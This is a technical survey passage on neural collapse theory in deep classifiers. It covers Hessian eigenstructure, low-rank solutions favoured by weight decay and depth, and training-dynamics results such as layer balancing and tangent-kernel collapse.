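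Under squared error, the loss has the same curvature for every image, so a linear layer's Hessian is a single Kronecker product. The first factor is the average of hhᵀ over the features h entering the layer. The second is AᵀA, where A is the product of all later weight matrices. In a collapsed network, each factor has C equal eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are the incoming class means for the first factor and the outgoing class means for the second.

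The layer's Hessian therefore has C² equal nonzero eigenvalues, and each eigenvector pairs one outgoing class mean with one incoming class mean. Changing W along such a pair moves the layer's response to one class's images towards the mean of the same class or another. The loss has no curvature in the remaining directions, because either no training image activates them or the later layers remove their effect. In the simulation above, 16 eigenvalues are nonzero, each about 0.12.

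The gradient of the loss, without the decay term, contains only the C pairs that combine a class with itself, in equal amounts. An image's output error is nonzero only at its correct class, so the backpropagated error points along that class's mean. This explains the tenths that Garrod and Keating measured in the last layers of their trained ResNet-20.

### The matrix of backpropagated errors

An appendix to the same paper gives the second-moment matrix of the errors for every possible label, as in Papyan's counterfactual errors but with equal weight on every label. At layer l, an image of class c with the assumed label c′ has an error proportional to oμ_c − μ_c′, where μ_c is now the class mean at that layer. At the optimum, the matrix has rank C. It has C − 1 equal eigenvalues

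(o√n)^((2L − 2l + 2)/(L+1)) · (1 + o²),

whose eigenvectors are the differences between class means. The remaining eigenvalue has (1 − o)² in place of (1 + o²), and its eigenvector is the global mean. In the simulation it would be about ten million times smaller than the others, so for practical purposes the errors have C − 1 directions.

Papyan found a second group of roughly C² smaller outliers in the errors. Garrod and Keating suggest that the choice of loss may explain the difference. The loss cannot be the whole explanation, because every error in a stack of linear layers is Aᵀ times a vector with C entries, so the errors span at most C dimensions under any loss. A larger group requires a backward pass that varies between images, for example through ReLU slopes.

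### Equal eigenvalues and the role of the loss

The Hessian does depend on the loss. Under squared error, the model gives C² equal outliers, whereas Papyan found separate groups of large and small outliers in cross-entropy networks. Under cross-entropy, the curvature depends on the predicted probabilities, and therefore on the image's class, so a single Kronecker product of averages doesn't describe the Hessian. This is also why KFAC misplaced the outliers in Papyan's networks.

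Garrod and Keating work out this case for a collapsed solution with weak decay. If the largest eigenvalue is β, another C − 1 equal β(C − 1)/C, and C² − 3C + 1 equal β/C. With ten classes, one eigenvalue is β, nine are 0.9β and 71 are 0.1β. The loss therefore produces the two groups even without scattered features.

The total is 81, whereas Papyan's account implies 100. Garrod and Keating attribute the gap to ReLU, which favours perpendicular class means of rank C over a simplex frame of rank C − 1. They have not worked out the cross-entropy case with ReLU layers.

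Gur-Ari and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gradient lies mostly along the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the C largest eigenvalues, and Garrod and Keating present their gradient theorem as an explanation. This observation fits cross-entropy better than squared error, under which all C² eigenvalues are equal, so no C of them are the largest. With cross-entropy, the gradient at a stationary point is −λW, which in the collapsed solution lies exactly along the eigenvector with eigenvalue β.

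Garrod and Keating measured slightly unequal eigenvalues on MNIST even with squared error, which they attribute to incomplete collapse and finite training. Their simulation supports this explanation, since its 16 outliers had converged to a common value after 50,000 passes.

ReLU layers raise a more serious difficulty. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) proves that collapse is optimal with ReLU at any depth, but only for two classes. With more classes, solutions of lower rank can have a smaller loss than collapsed ones, as can also happen in deep linear models under cross-entropy. Garrod and Keating therefore limit their ReLU theorems to the best collapsed solutions. In these solutions, no hidden unit receives a negative pre-activation, so ReLU changes nothing and the linear formulas apply. Their ReLU simulation ran for up to three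 million passes.

They also extend the result from single layers to the Hessian of the whole network, in the limit of many collapsed layers. The proof assumes that each layer's part of the Hessian has a similar size, so that the contribution of a fixed number of early layers becomes negligible. Papyan's networks had only eight layers, and the early ones had no visible class outliers, so the theorem is weak evidence about networks of that size.

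### What free features leave out

The model's objective does not include the images, so a photograph of a cat and a field of random pixels labelled "cat" have the same optimal features. This agrees with the collapse seen under random labels, but it also means that the model does not account for how hard the data is. It predicts perfectly tight clusters for both MNIST and ImageNet, although the measured NC1 was far higher on ImageNet. It also cannot predict test accuracy, since it assigns no features to new images. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge this.

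Results vary more when the analysis includes the data. *CÆNL* (2026) summarizes work by Hong and Ling on shallow ReLU networks, where neural collapse depends on the architecture and on how strongly the class signal stands out from the noise. When the signal is weak, a network can reach neural collapse and still generalize poorly.

The model also does not show that a network can reach the optimal features. Universal approximation guarantees that suitable weights exist for a large enough network, but not that they are small or that gradient descent finds them. In a real network, all images share the same weights, so changing one image's features changes those of others as well. Separating two similar images from different classes may take large weights, whereas the model penalizes every image's features at the same rate. The saddle-point theorems do not help here, because they assume that W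 and the features can vary independently.

*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* reports that collapse broke down completely when the outputs of a randomly initialized ResNet replaced the trained free features. The collapsed layers alone do not tighten arbitrary inputs, so the earlier part of the network has to supply suitable features.

Garrod and Keating defend the model mainly by its predictions. Researchers used it to predict how unequal class sizes distort the frame, and to derive the Hessian's eigenvectors before anyone had measured them. Garrod and Keating apply it only to very large networks at convergence, not to the path of training. *CÆNL* cites a proof that approximate collapse is globally optimal in certain regularized ResNets and transformers, with real inputs instead of free features, and that the approximation improves with depth.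 The proof supports free features as a description of the best solution in deep networks, but it does not show that training reaches that solution.

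## When weight decay favours fewer directions than collapse does

In the unconstrained feature model, where the features are free variables, weight decay helps to produce collapse because the collapsed solution has the smallest weights and features for the logits it produces. That argument was made for a single weight matrix. With several, weight decay can favour matrices of lower rank than collapse gives them. The rank limit of C at collapsed stationary points is only an upper limit, so it doesn't rule this out.

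### How the penalty depends on depth

Suppose k numbers must multiply to σ. The average of their squares is at least the geometric mean of their squares, σ^(2/k), so the squares add up to at least kσ^(2/k). The sum reaches this minimum when the numbers all have the same size. For example, two 4s and four 2s both multiply to 16, but the squares of the two 4s add up to 32, while those of the four 2s add up to 16.

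Shang and colleagues proved the matrix version in 2020. If k matrices multiply to M, and the layers between them are wide enough, their smallest total squared norm is

k · (σ₁^(2/k) + σ₂^(2/k) + …),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the nonzero singular values of M. To reach it, each singular value must be split equally among the factors, and the singular vectors of neighbouring matrices must line up. A stack of L weight matrices on top of free features has k = L + 1 factors.

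With two factors, the bracket is the sum of the singular values. As k grows, the exponent 2/k approaches zero and every nonzero singular value counts for about 1, whatever its size, so weight decay in a deep stack comes close to penalizing the rank. With 20 factors, a singular value of 100 counts as 1.58 and one of 0.01 as 0.63. Shrinking a singular value therefore lowers the penalty only a little, while setting it to zero removes its whole contribution.

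Suppose there are ten classes with one image each, and every correct logit must exceed the other logits of its image by at least 1. The collapsed solution gives the correct class a logit of 0.9 and each other class −0.1. This table of logits has nine nonzero singular values, all equal to 1.

Alternatively, we can group the classes into five pairs. The two class means in a pair point in opposite directions, and means from different pairs are perpendicular. The logits are 1 for the correct class, −1 for its partner and 0 for the rest, so the logit matrix has five singular values of 2.

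We can also place the ten class means at equal distances around a circle and use their inner products as logits. Neighbours are only 36 degrees apart, so the logits have to be large, with 5.24 for the correct class and 4.24 for each neighbour. The table of logits has only two nonzero singular values, both 26.2.

The bracket in the formula then has these values:

| Weight matrices (L) | Simplex frame, rank 9 | Opposite pairs, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
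| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Of the three arrangements, the simplex frame has the lowest weight decay penalty with one weight matrix, the pairs have the lowest with two to four, and the circle has the lowest with five or more.

The comparison between the simplex frame and the pairs also applies to cross-entropy, which depends only on the gaps between logits. At the same scale, every gap in the paired solution is at least as large as in the collapsed one, and the gap to the partner class is twice as large, so the paired solution has a lower loss as well as a smaller penalty. Garrod and Keating use this comparison in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* to prove that collapse is never the global minimum of a deep linear model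 trained with cross-entropy if it has at least three weight matrices and four classes, or two weight matrices and six classes. They also prove that any fixed arrangement whose rank is higher than the labels require is worse than a lower-rank one once the stack is deep enough. As the circle shows, rank two is enough for any number of classes.

### Squared error, with and without ReLU

Squared error is stricter because it requires particular logits, not just gaps between them. With linear layers and no bias, the logits should form a matrix with ones for the correct classes and zeros elsewhere, and all C singular values of this matrix are equal. If z is the size of one of them in the network's output, its contribution to the objective is (1 − z)²/(2C) plus a penalty proportional to z^(2/k). Each singular value contributes independently and in the same way, so if keeping one lowers the objective,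 keeping each of the others does too. Adding layers increases the penalty on each direction, but it can't make the network drop some directions and keep others. This is why the optimality result of Dang and colleagues holds for any number of linear layers.

A ReLU before the last weight matrix breaks this argument, because it can raise the rank:

```
 1   0  −1   0            1  0  0  0
 0   1   0  −1    ReLU    0  1  0  0
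−1   0   1   0    --->    0  0  1  0
 0  −1   0   1            0  0  0  1
```

The left-hand table has rank two, because its last two rows are the first two with the signs reversed, while the right-hand table has rank four. The earlier layers can therefore have low rank while the output still fits every label.

In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) constructed a solution of this kind with lower regularised loss than collapse. Joining every pair of five points gives ten lines, one for each of ten classes. Each point corresponds to one kind of unit in the intermediate layers, and an image activates the two kinds at the ends of its class's line. These features are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The ten class means span only five dimensions.

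The last hidden layer has one kind of unit per line. Each unit gives weight −1 to the two points on its line and +1 to the other three. Up to scale, its pre-activation is −2 for its own class, 0 for the six classes whose lines share a point with its line, and 2 for the remaining three. The matrix of these pre-activations across units and classes still has rank five. ReLU turns the −2s into zeros and raises the rank to ten, so the last weight matrix can fit all ten labels.

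With r points, the same recipe handles r(r − 1)/2 classes, so the rank of the intermediate layers grows only with the square root of C. For 1,000 classes, 46 points are enough. In this model, which has no biases, collapse requires rank 1,000.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that this solution has a lower loss than any collapsed one if every layer has at least C units and there are either at least four weight matrices and at least six classes, or three weight matrices and at least ten classes. For four weight matrices, ten classes of 50 images and λ = 0.004, their formulas give a loss of about 0.215 for the collapsed solution and 0.175 for the alternative. The penalty makes up about 98 per cent of the collapsed solution's loss, so reducing it can lower the loss substantially. The advantage grows with the number of classes. Collapse remains optimal with two classes or with two weight matrices,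 the cases that earlier proofs had covered.

The proven thresholds are probably not the true ones. In simulations, gradient descent found solutions better than collapse with four weight matrices and as few as three classes. With three weight matrices it needed at least seven classes, and the difference at seven was tiny. The graph solution isn't always the best, since training found slightly better ones for six and 15 classes.

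### What survives of collapse

Súkeník and colleagues prove that every optimal solution of their ReLU model still satisfies NC1 exactly in the last hidden layer, so all images of a class have the same features there. Suppose that two images of one class had different features x and y. Giving the whole class either x or y would also be optimal, with the same weights. The stationarity equation for the last weight matrix would hold in both cases, so a·xᵀ = b·yᵀ, where a and b are the two images' errors. This means x and y lie along the same line. The objective has a single minimum along that line, so x and y must be equal.

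For the other layers, they prove only an approximate version, in which a smooth function replaces ReLU on an interval of length ε near zero. The distance between two images of a class is then at most a constant times ε. But the constant contains one over the product of all the decay strengths. With the settings above and hidden layers of 30 units, the constant is about three billion, so the bound is informative only if ε is extremely small. The experiments are better evidence, because all of them ended with NC1 in every layer.

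NC2 does not hold, even in the last hidden layer. In the ten-class graph solution, the centred class means have four singular values that are twice as large as the other five, whereas a simplex frame has nine equal singular values.

Each weight matrix can still be a sum of one product per class, as the stationarity equation requires when the classes have collapsed, but the class means in these products are no longer independent. The matrix cannot be read as a list of ten separate class directions, because several classes share each direction it uses.

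### What training finds

In the free-feature model with the settings above, gradient descent reached an average loss over ten runs that was below that of the collapsed solution and close to that of the graph solution. Within each run, all intermediate layers had the same rank, which was between 5 and 8. In a few runs, the inner products between class means matched those of the graph solution exactly. With seven weight matrices and 15 classes, the early layers had rank 3, half the rank of the graph solution for 15 classes.

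Súkeník and colleagues then attached four fully connected layers to a ResNet-20, trained it on CIFAR-10, and penalized only those layers and the features entering them. The class means in the intermediate layers had rank 5 or 6 across five runs. Finally, they used five fully connected layers and applied ordinary weight decay to all weights. The third layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, and one MNIST run again reached the graph solution.

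These last runs used λ = 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, 160 and 80 times the value Papyan and colleagues used in the original study of neural collapse. Súkeník and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 weight decay must be high for the rank to fall below ten. The experiments therefore show that real networks can reach these solutions, but they are weak evidence that networks trained with common settings do.

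Three settings affected the outcome:

- **Weight decay.** Stronger decay gave lower ranks in all three set-ups. In the free-feature model, very weak decay sometimes led to collapse, and very strong decay never did.
- **Learning rate.** With the penalty on features, higher rates tended to give lower ranks, though the trend was noisier than for weight decay. With ordinary weight decay there was no clear relation, because training diverged at high rates.
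- **Width.** In the free-feature model, wider layers made collapse much more likely. Since collapse has the higher loss, widening the network made the final loss worse.

### Why collapse is still common

Garrod and Keating's paper on persistence offers an explanation for the deep linear model with cross-entropy. They prove that, when λ is small, some collapsed solutions are stationary points where the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. These solutions are local minima or flat saddle points, and gradient descent can easily end at one. With a single weight matrix, gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse solution this way.

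Garrod and Keating's second argument concerns how many settings of the weights correspond to each solution. Rotating the features between two layers, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the logits unchanged, so each table of logits belongs to a family of networks. They compare the dimensions of these families. The ratio of the collapsed family's dimension to that of a solution of rank r is below one when the width equals C, and rises towards (C − 1)/r as the width grows. For ten classes and the paired solution, the limit is 1.8. In very wide networks, collapse therefore takes up more of the space of good solutions.

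A larger family doesn't have to attract more training runs, and they present the argument as a heuristic. It fits their simulations with two weight matrices and ten classes, where collapse was unlikely in narrow networks and became more frequent as the width grew or λ fell. They also checked whether collapse is favoured because it lies in a flatter region of the loss. As λ tends to zero, the curvatures at the collapsed and paired solutions both vanish and their ratio tends to a constant, so flatness alone doesn't seem to explain the preference. The losses of both solutions also tend to zero, so switching between them would reduce the loss very little.

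### Low rank without weight decay

All these results include a weight decay penalty, but depth alone is enough to produce the low rank. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows this for the deep linear model with free features, trained with cross-entropy and no penalty.

Without penalties, only the proportions of the weights can settle, as in the single-layer model. Once the loss is low enough, training with very small steps drives these proportions towards a stationary point of a simpler problem, which is to minimise the total squared norm while every correct logit exceeds the others by at least 1. The table above compares solutions to this problem. Collapse is therefore suboptimal at the same thresholds as with weight decay, although Garrod and colleagues prove that it is still a local optimum.

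Logit size also explains the paired solution's advantage. If every matrix has norm one and r equal singular values, each singular value is 1/√r, and a product of L + 1 such matrices has norm r^(−L/2). With ten classes and four weight matrices, the paired solution's logits therefore have (9/5)² = 3.24 times the norm of the collapsed solution's. The collapsed solution separates the classes by wider angles, but the paired solution's larger logits reduce the loss by more.

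Garrod and colleagues prove that the best solution is the circle as the number of layers goes to infinity. They assume that the features are collapsed and of equal length, and that the logits are inner products of one set of vectors, one per class. The circle is a softmax code, Jiang and colleagues' 2023 term for the arrangements with the widest margins when a layer has too few features for a simplex frame. A deep stack thus has the same best arrangement as a network with only two features, even though the stack has room for all the classes.

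In simulations with ten weight matrices, the classes were equally spaced on a circle in every run that ended at rank two. At a depth of four, runs that ended at rank r had almost the same margins as single-layer models with only r features. To speed up convergence, these runs used weight decay of 0.001 for the first 200,000 passes and none for the last 100,000, so they isolate the effect of depth less cleanly than the theorem does.

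Depth also affects early training. Garrod and colleagues use the special Hadamard starting points from their earlier work on a single layer, for which only the singular values of the logits change. While these are small, each singular value a grows at a rate of about a^(2L/(L+1)). With L = 3, the exponent is 1.5, so a singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast in relative terms. Small initial differences therefore widen, and a few directions can dominate before the logits are large enough for collapse to become stable. With L = 1, all the singular values grow at nearly the same relative rate, but the larger ones grow slightly more slowly, so the values even out.

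Width counteracts this tendency. In the limit of very wide layers and small random starting weights, the logits initially move exactly towards a simplex frame, so all C − 1 singular values begin to grow equally, leaving few differences for depth to amplify. This explains more directly than counting solutions does why wide networks collapse, though the theorem covers only the first instant of training.

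Garrod and colleagues tested both effects without weight decay. They trained a ResNet-20 followed by fully connected ReLU layers for 4,000 passes over MNIST and 5,000 over CIFAR-10. They then measured the effective rank of the class-average logits, which equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal and is lower when they are uneven. With one layer after the ResNet, the effective rank was about nine, as expected under collapse. It fell as they added layers, up to eight, and fell more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With three layers, increasing the width from 50 to 200 units generally raised the effective rank.

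Among 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to have worse test performance. The networks also varied in depth and width, so this correlation doesn't show that low rank caused the worse performance.

Garrod and colleagues also suggest that skip connections may help explain why the 2020 study saw no low-rank alternatives. Most of its networks had skip connections, and VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse. Their suggestion agrees with the proof that approximate collapse is optimal in certain regularized ResNets, but they have not tested it by adding or removing skip connections.

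## Theory of the training process

The stationarity equation and the free-feature models describe where training could end, but not how the weights get there from random starting values or whether a few hundred passes through the data are enough. Theories of the training process address part of this. Weight decay erases old updates and makes neighbouring linear layers match. Under some assumptions, the network also corrects errors shared by a whole class before it corrects those of individual images.

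### Erasing old updates

Writing out k consecutive SGD updates gives

W_k = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ W₀ − η Σ_j (1 − ηλ)^(k−1−j) G_j,

where W₀ is the matrix at the start of the stretch and G_j is the batch gradient at step j. In a fully connected layer, each G_j is an average of B products δhᵀ, so the sum has rank at most Bk. Galanti and colleagues conclude that W_k lies within (1 − ηλ)ᵏ‖W₀‖ of a matrix with that rank. The argument needs no assumptions about the images, the labels or convergence.

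To turn this into a statement about the shape of W, Galanti and colleagues divide W by its current norm and assume that the norm stops changing from one step to the next. Without this assumption, the conclusion could fail. If the gradients were zero, for example, decay would multiply W by the same factor at every step, so W would shrink towards zero but keep its full rank. The researchers checked the assumption on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, where the ratio of norms between successive epochs approached one.

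With learning rate η = 0.1, weight decay λ = 0.0005 and batch size B = 128, shrinking the old matrix to 5 per cent takes about 60,000 steps, or 150 passes through 50,000 images. By then the sum contains about 7.7 million terms. The rank of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix can't exceed 2,048, and the bound reaches that value after 16 steps, when the old matrix has shrunk by less than 0.1 per cent. After that, the bound doesn't restrict the rank of such a layer.

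Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the rank is loose. To show that it can still rule out some ranks, they trained a network with 10,000 units per layer on CIFAR10, using batches of six images and λ = 0.016 (0.008 in their notation). If the low-rank matrix may differ from W by 30 per cent of W's norm, the bound is about 7,100. It doesn't grow with the width of the network, but it is hundreds of times larger than the number of classes.

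Class structure can reduce the rank to about C. If all images of a class share the same features and errors, and these keep their directions throughout the 60,000 steps, the class contributes a single outer product. This holds even if the errors shrink, because that changes only the size of the product.

If a class's mean error keeps its direction while its mean feature vector turns, the class still contributes a single outer product, of the error direction with a weighted sum of the feature means. The rank of its contribution rises above one only if both turn. If each turns steadily through 30 degrees in a plane and all steps count equally, the second singular value of the contribution is only 2.3 per cent of the first. If they turn through 90 degrees, it is 22 per cent.

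### What the batch size changes

The bound on the rank is proportional to B/(ηλ), so Galanti and colleagues predicted that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay would all lower the rank. They confirmed this in several architectures by counting the singular values above their tolerance. Without weight decay, the batch size had little effect on the rank.

The lower rank with smaller batches is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because it could come from extra weight decay alone. Every run lasted the same number of epochs, so a run with batches of 8 took 16 times as many steps as one with batches of 128, and weight decay shrank the old weights 16 times as often. Plots of individual singular values also show that the number of large ones was generally independent of batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. Batch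 size therefore seems to affect how far the small singular values shrink, while something else sets the number of large ones.

### Why minibatch training keeps moving

A related argument shows that weight decay and minibatches together keep the weights changing unless W has rank one. If W stays fixed whichever batch comes next, every batch gradient must equal −λW. Replacing one image in a batch with another then leaves the gradient unchanged, so the two images must have the same product δhᵀ. This holds for every pair of images, so W has rank one.

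Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss*, proved a version of this for two-class ReLU networks whose weight matrices are rescaled to norm one. If no batch changes the weights of such a network, its matrices have rank at most two. They conclude that SGD with weight decay always keeps some gradient noise. Without decay, a network trained with squared error can fit every label exactly, which makes every batch gradient zero and leaves the rank unconstrained.

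With three or more classes, the output errors of different classes point in different directions, so the products of errors and features can't all be equal unless they are zero. The last layer therefore can't stay fixed at useful weights with ordinary random batches. Batches with equal numbers of images from each class impose a weaker condition. We can then swap only images of the same class, so the products need to be equal only within each class. This allows W to have rank C, and a fully collapsed network satisfies the condition. Before full collapse, the remaining noise may help to align features, errors and weights, but that requires a separate theory.

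### Matching neighbouring layers

Suppose that a network ends in two linear layers, W₁ followed by W₂. Let x be the features entering W₁, δ the error at the output of W₂, and A the average of δxᵀ. By the chain rule, the gradient of W₂ is AW₁ᵀ and that of W₁ is W₂ᵀA. If the steps are very small, training follows a smooth curve in a time t that advances by η per step. Along this curve,

d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = −(W₂ᵀAW₁ᵀ + W₁AᵀW₂) − 2λ W₂ᵀW₂

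d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = −(W₂ᵀAW₁ᵀ + W₁AᵀW₂) − 2λ W₁W₁ᵀ.

The loss terms in brackets cancel in the difference D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, as they do at a stationary point. D therefore shrinks as exp(−2λt), whatever the data and the loss. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it halves in about 6,900 steps, or nearly 18 passes through CIFAR-10. When D is zero, the layers are balanced: they have the same nonzero singular values, and the row space of W₂ equals the column space of W₁.

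A network with two layers of one weight each shows the effect of weight decay. If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, their product is 3 and D = w₂² − w₁² = 1 − 9 = −8. Without decay, D stays at −8 throughout training, so the trained weights still depend on their initial values. With decay, D goes to zero. If the loss holds the product at 3, both weights approach 1.73, and the sum of their squares falls from 10 to 6.

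Because training steps have a finite size, each one adds a term of order η² to D. Weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of D per step, so D settles at a level proportional to η/λ. With ReLU between the layers, the loss terms cancel only on the diagonal of D. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights still approach equal length, but the directions need not match.

### From balance to collapse

Balance rules out features to which the classifier gives zero weight. If W₂ gave zero weight to such a feature, the corresponding diagonal entry of W₂ᵀW₂ would be zero. Balance would make the same entry of W₁W₁ᵀ zero, so W₁ would never produce that feature. Any variation in the penultimate features therefore changes the outputs. If the outputs nearly match the one-hot labels, they barely vary within a class, so the features can't vary much either.

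Jacot, Súkeník, Wang and Mondelli make this precise in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. Let ε₁ be the distance between the network's outputs and the labels, and ε₂ the largest imbalance between neighbouring linear layers. If the weights and features stay bounded, the simpler NC1 ratio is at most of order (ε₁ + √ε₂)².

They then prove that gradient descent on squared error with weight decay makes both quantities small. The theorem assumes:

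- at least two linear layers at the end of the network;
- a first hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training images, and no later layer wider than the one before it;
- a smooth activation function whose slope stays between a positive constant and one, which excludes ReLU;
- suitable starting weights, for example a small second layer and large other layers;
- gradients from the full training set, and a sufficiently small learning rate.

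The wide first layer ensures that training fits the labels. With that many units, the images' first-layer features can be linearly independent, which prevents the errors of different images from cancelling in the gradient. Near the starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is then at least a fixed multiple of the loss, so the loss falls by a constant fraction per step until it is of order λ. This takes on the order of 1/η steps, while balancing the linear layers takes on the order of 1/(ηλ). The learning rate is small enough to keep the loss from rising, so the network continues to fit the labels while the features collapse.

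*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* uses this separation to explain grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. It measures collapse by the variance within classes divided by the squared length of the longest feature vector. Under the same kind of assumptions, on the order of log(1/ε₁)/η steps are enough to bring the loss below ε₁, and a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ) is enough for collapse to a similar tolerance. The theorem doesn't rule out earlier collapse.

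The evidence for the delay is experimental. A four-layer ReLU network on MNIST that started with weights eight times the usual size fitted the training images early. Its test accuracy rose only when the variance within classes fell, and both happened sooner with stronger decay. The run with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 had collapsed by step 100,000, which equals 1/(ηλ). The optimizer was AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover, and decay had more to remove than usual because the starting weights were so large.

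### The frame and the classifier

The theorem about gradient descent covers only NC1. For NC2 and NC3, Jacot and colleagues need a further assumption about the condition number of the linear layers' product, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. In J balanced linear layers, every layer contributes equally to this ratio, so if the product has condition number κ, the last matrix has a condition number of roughly κ^(1/J). With κ = 100, that is 10 for two layers, 1.6 for ten and 1.05 for a hundred.

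If the last weight matrix has condition number one, its singular values are equal, and the class means are perpendicular to each other and line up with its rows. NC2 and NC3 take this form when there is no bias. For κ = 100, the guaranteed average cosine between an image's features and its class's row is only 0.44 with ten linear layers and 0.91 with a hundred, even if ε₁ and ε₂ are zero.

Jacot and colleagues give two situations in which κ stays bounded as J grows:

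- **Near a global optimum.** We can compare the network with one whose nonlinear layers already output the labels and whose linear layers are identity matrices. Each identity costs C in squared weights. A product with unequal singular values would cost more, by an amount that grows with log κ and doesn't fade with depth, so an optimal network can't have a very large κ. But the limit contains a ratio of singular values of the data and the labels raised to the power C. With ten classes, a ratio of 3 contributes a factor of about 59,000, which ten linear layers would reduce to 3 and a hundred to 1.1.
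- **Stability at a large learning rate.** Gradient descent is stable only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below 2/η. A large η therefore limits how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, which in turn bounds the condition number of the product from some linear layer to the output.

The second route doesn't yet combine with the NC1 theorem, because it is useful when the learning rate η is of order one over the depth, while the proof of NC1 needs η to be exponentially small in the depth. Jacot and colleagues hope that a more careful analysis will close this gap. Their work therefore contains a complete proof, from starting weights to the end of training, for NC1 but not for NC2 or NC3.

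Their experiments agree with the theory in settings that it doesn't cover. They attached heads with one to six linear layers to a ResNet-20 and to a fully connected ReLU network. The class means entering the last layer became closer to perpendicular as the head got deeper, while NC1 depended little on the head's depth. The imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially to a plateau, then fell again, more slowly, after a cut in the learning rate. This fits a floor proportional to η/λ and a decay rate proportional to ηλ. Nonlinear layers stayed much less balanced than the linear ones, although in deeper networks they became more balanced and used ReLU's zero region less.

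### What decay changes after the labels fit

Xu and colleagues use a simplified model with squared error to show why weight decay keeps a network changing after it has fitted its labels. They write the network's output as a scale ρ times the output of a network whose weight matrices all have norm one, and add a penalty of λρ². The two classes have labels 1 and −1. The normalized margin a is the output of the norm-one network multiplied by the label, so the full network fits an image exactly when ρa = 1.

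If all images have the same margin a, the scale ρ settles at a/(a² + λ), and the remaining loss is λ/(a² + λ). In the networks of Xu and colleagues, the largest normalized margins were about 0.002, so fitting the labels needs a ρ of about 500. A penalty of λ = 4 × 10⁻⁸ lowers this to 495, which makes the output 0.99 and the loss 0.0099. The loss can then fall further only if the weight matrices turn in a way that increases the margin. Doubling the margin to 0.004 would cut the loss to 0.0025.

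Decay thus favours larger margins and a smaller ρ even after the network classifies everything correctly. Without decay, the result depends on the initial scale, and a small initial scale favours a small ρ. Xu and colleagues assume that training avoids poor local minima and saddle points.

Their proof of neural collapse assumes that every image's output ends up at 1 − ε times its label, with the same ε for all images, much as Rangamani and Banburski assume. If SGD on batches of one image no longer changes the weights, each image's features must equal its normalized output times the last layer's weight vector. Images in the same class then have equal outputs, and so equal features. But their own rank argument shows that SGD generally can't reach a point where no batch changes the weights. So they expect the margins to become very close but never exactly equal. In their experiments on two CIFAR10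 classes, the margins concentrated in a narrow range.

### Errors that a class shares vanish first

While the balance argument tracks the weights, another approach uses the tangent kernel to track the network's outputs. The kernel value for two images is the inner product of the output's gradients at each image, taken with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a small training step on one image changes the output for the other. If the error on image j is r_j, a step on that image with learning rate η changes the output for image i by −η times their kernel value times r_j.

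In extremely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training and does not depend on the labels. Earlier studies found that in ordinary classifiers it develops class blocks, with larger values for pairs of images from the same class. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) assumes an exact version of this pattern, in which the kernel has one value for an image with itself, a smaller one for two images of the same class, and a still smaller one for images of different classes. The paper also assumes squared error, balanced classes and no interaction between different output units.

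Take ten classes of 100 images and kernel values 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The rate at which an error shrinks depends on how widely the images share it:

| Error on one output unit | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same on all images | 1 + 99 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.1 | 140.5 |
| +1 on one class, −1 on another | 1 + 99 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.1 | 40.5 |
| +1 on one image, −1 on another of its class | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

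The global mean of the errors therefore vanishes first, then the differences between class means, and finally the differences between images of one class. In this example, when the differences between class means have fallen to a thousandth of their starting size, the differences within classes have shrunk by only 8 per cent.

This order seems to conflict with the idea that class-mean errors build the weights, because those errors disappear before the individual ones, but the model has no weight decay. With decay, the stationarity equation requires nonzero errors to maintain nonzero weights, so if the errors become the same within each class, their class means can't vanish completely.

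### The condition for collapse

Vanishing errors don't imply collapsed features. Seleznova and colleagues assume that the features' own tangent kernel also has class blocks, and derive how the features move. Let S contain the deviations of the penultimate features from their class means. Then

dS/dt = −κ WᵀW S,

where W is the classifier and κ is the difference between the feature kernel's values for an image with itself and for two images of one class. A deviation in a direction that W ignores gives WS = 0 and never shrinks, so the features can stay scattered after the network has fitted every label. This is the same gap that balance closes in a pair of linear layers.

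Whether neural collapse occurs here depends on a matrix that stays constant throughout training. It equals WᵀW divided by the number of images per class, minus one term built from the class means and another from the features' deviations from those means. It corresponds to w₂² − w₁² in the two-weight example without decay. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the features can't deviate in directions that W maps to zero, which gives NC1. If the matrix is zero and the global mean of the features is also zero, all four properties follow. If the global mean is not zero, the centred class means can form a simplex frame without the classifier being aligned with them. Seleznova and colleagues therefore suspect that normalization layers, which keep the global mean near zero, contribute to collapse.

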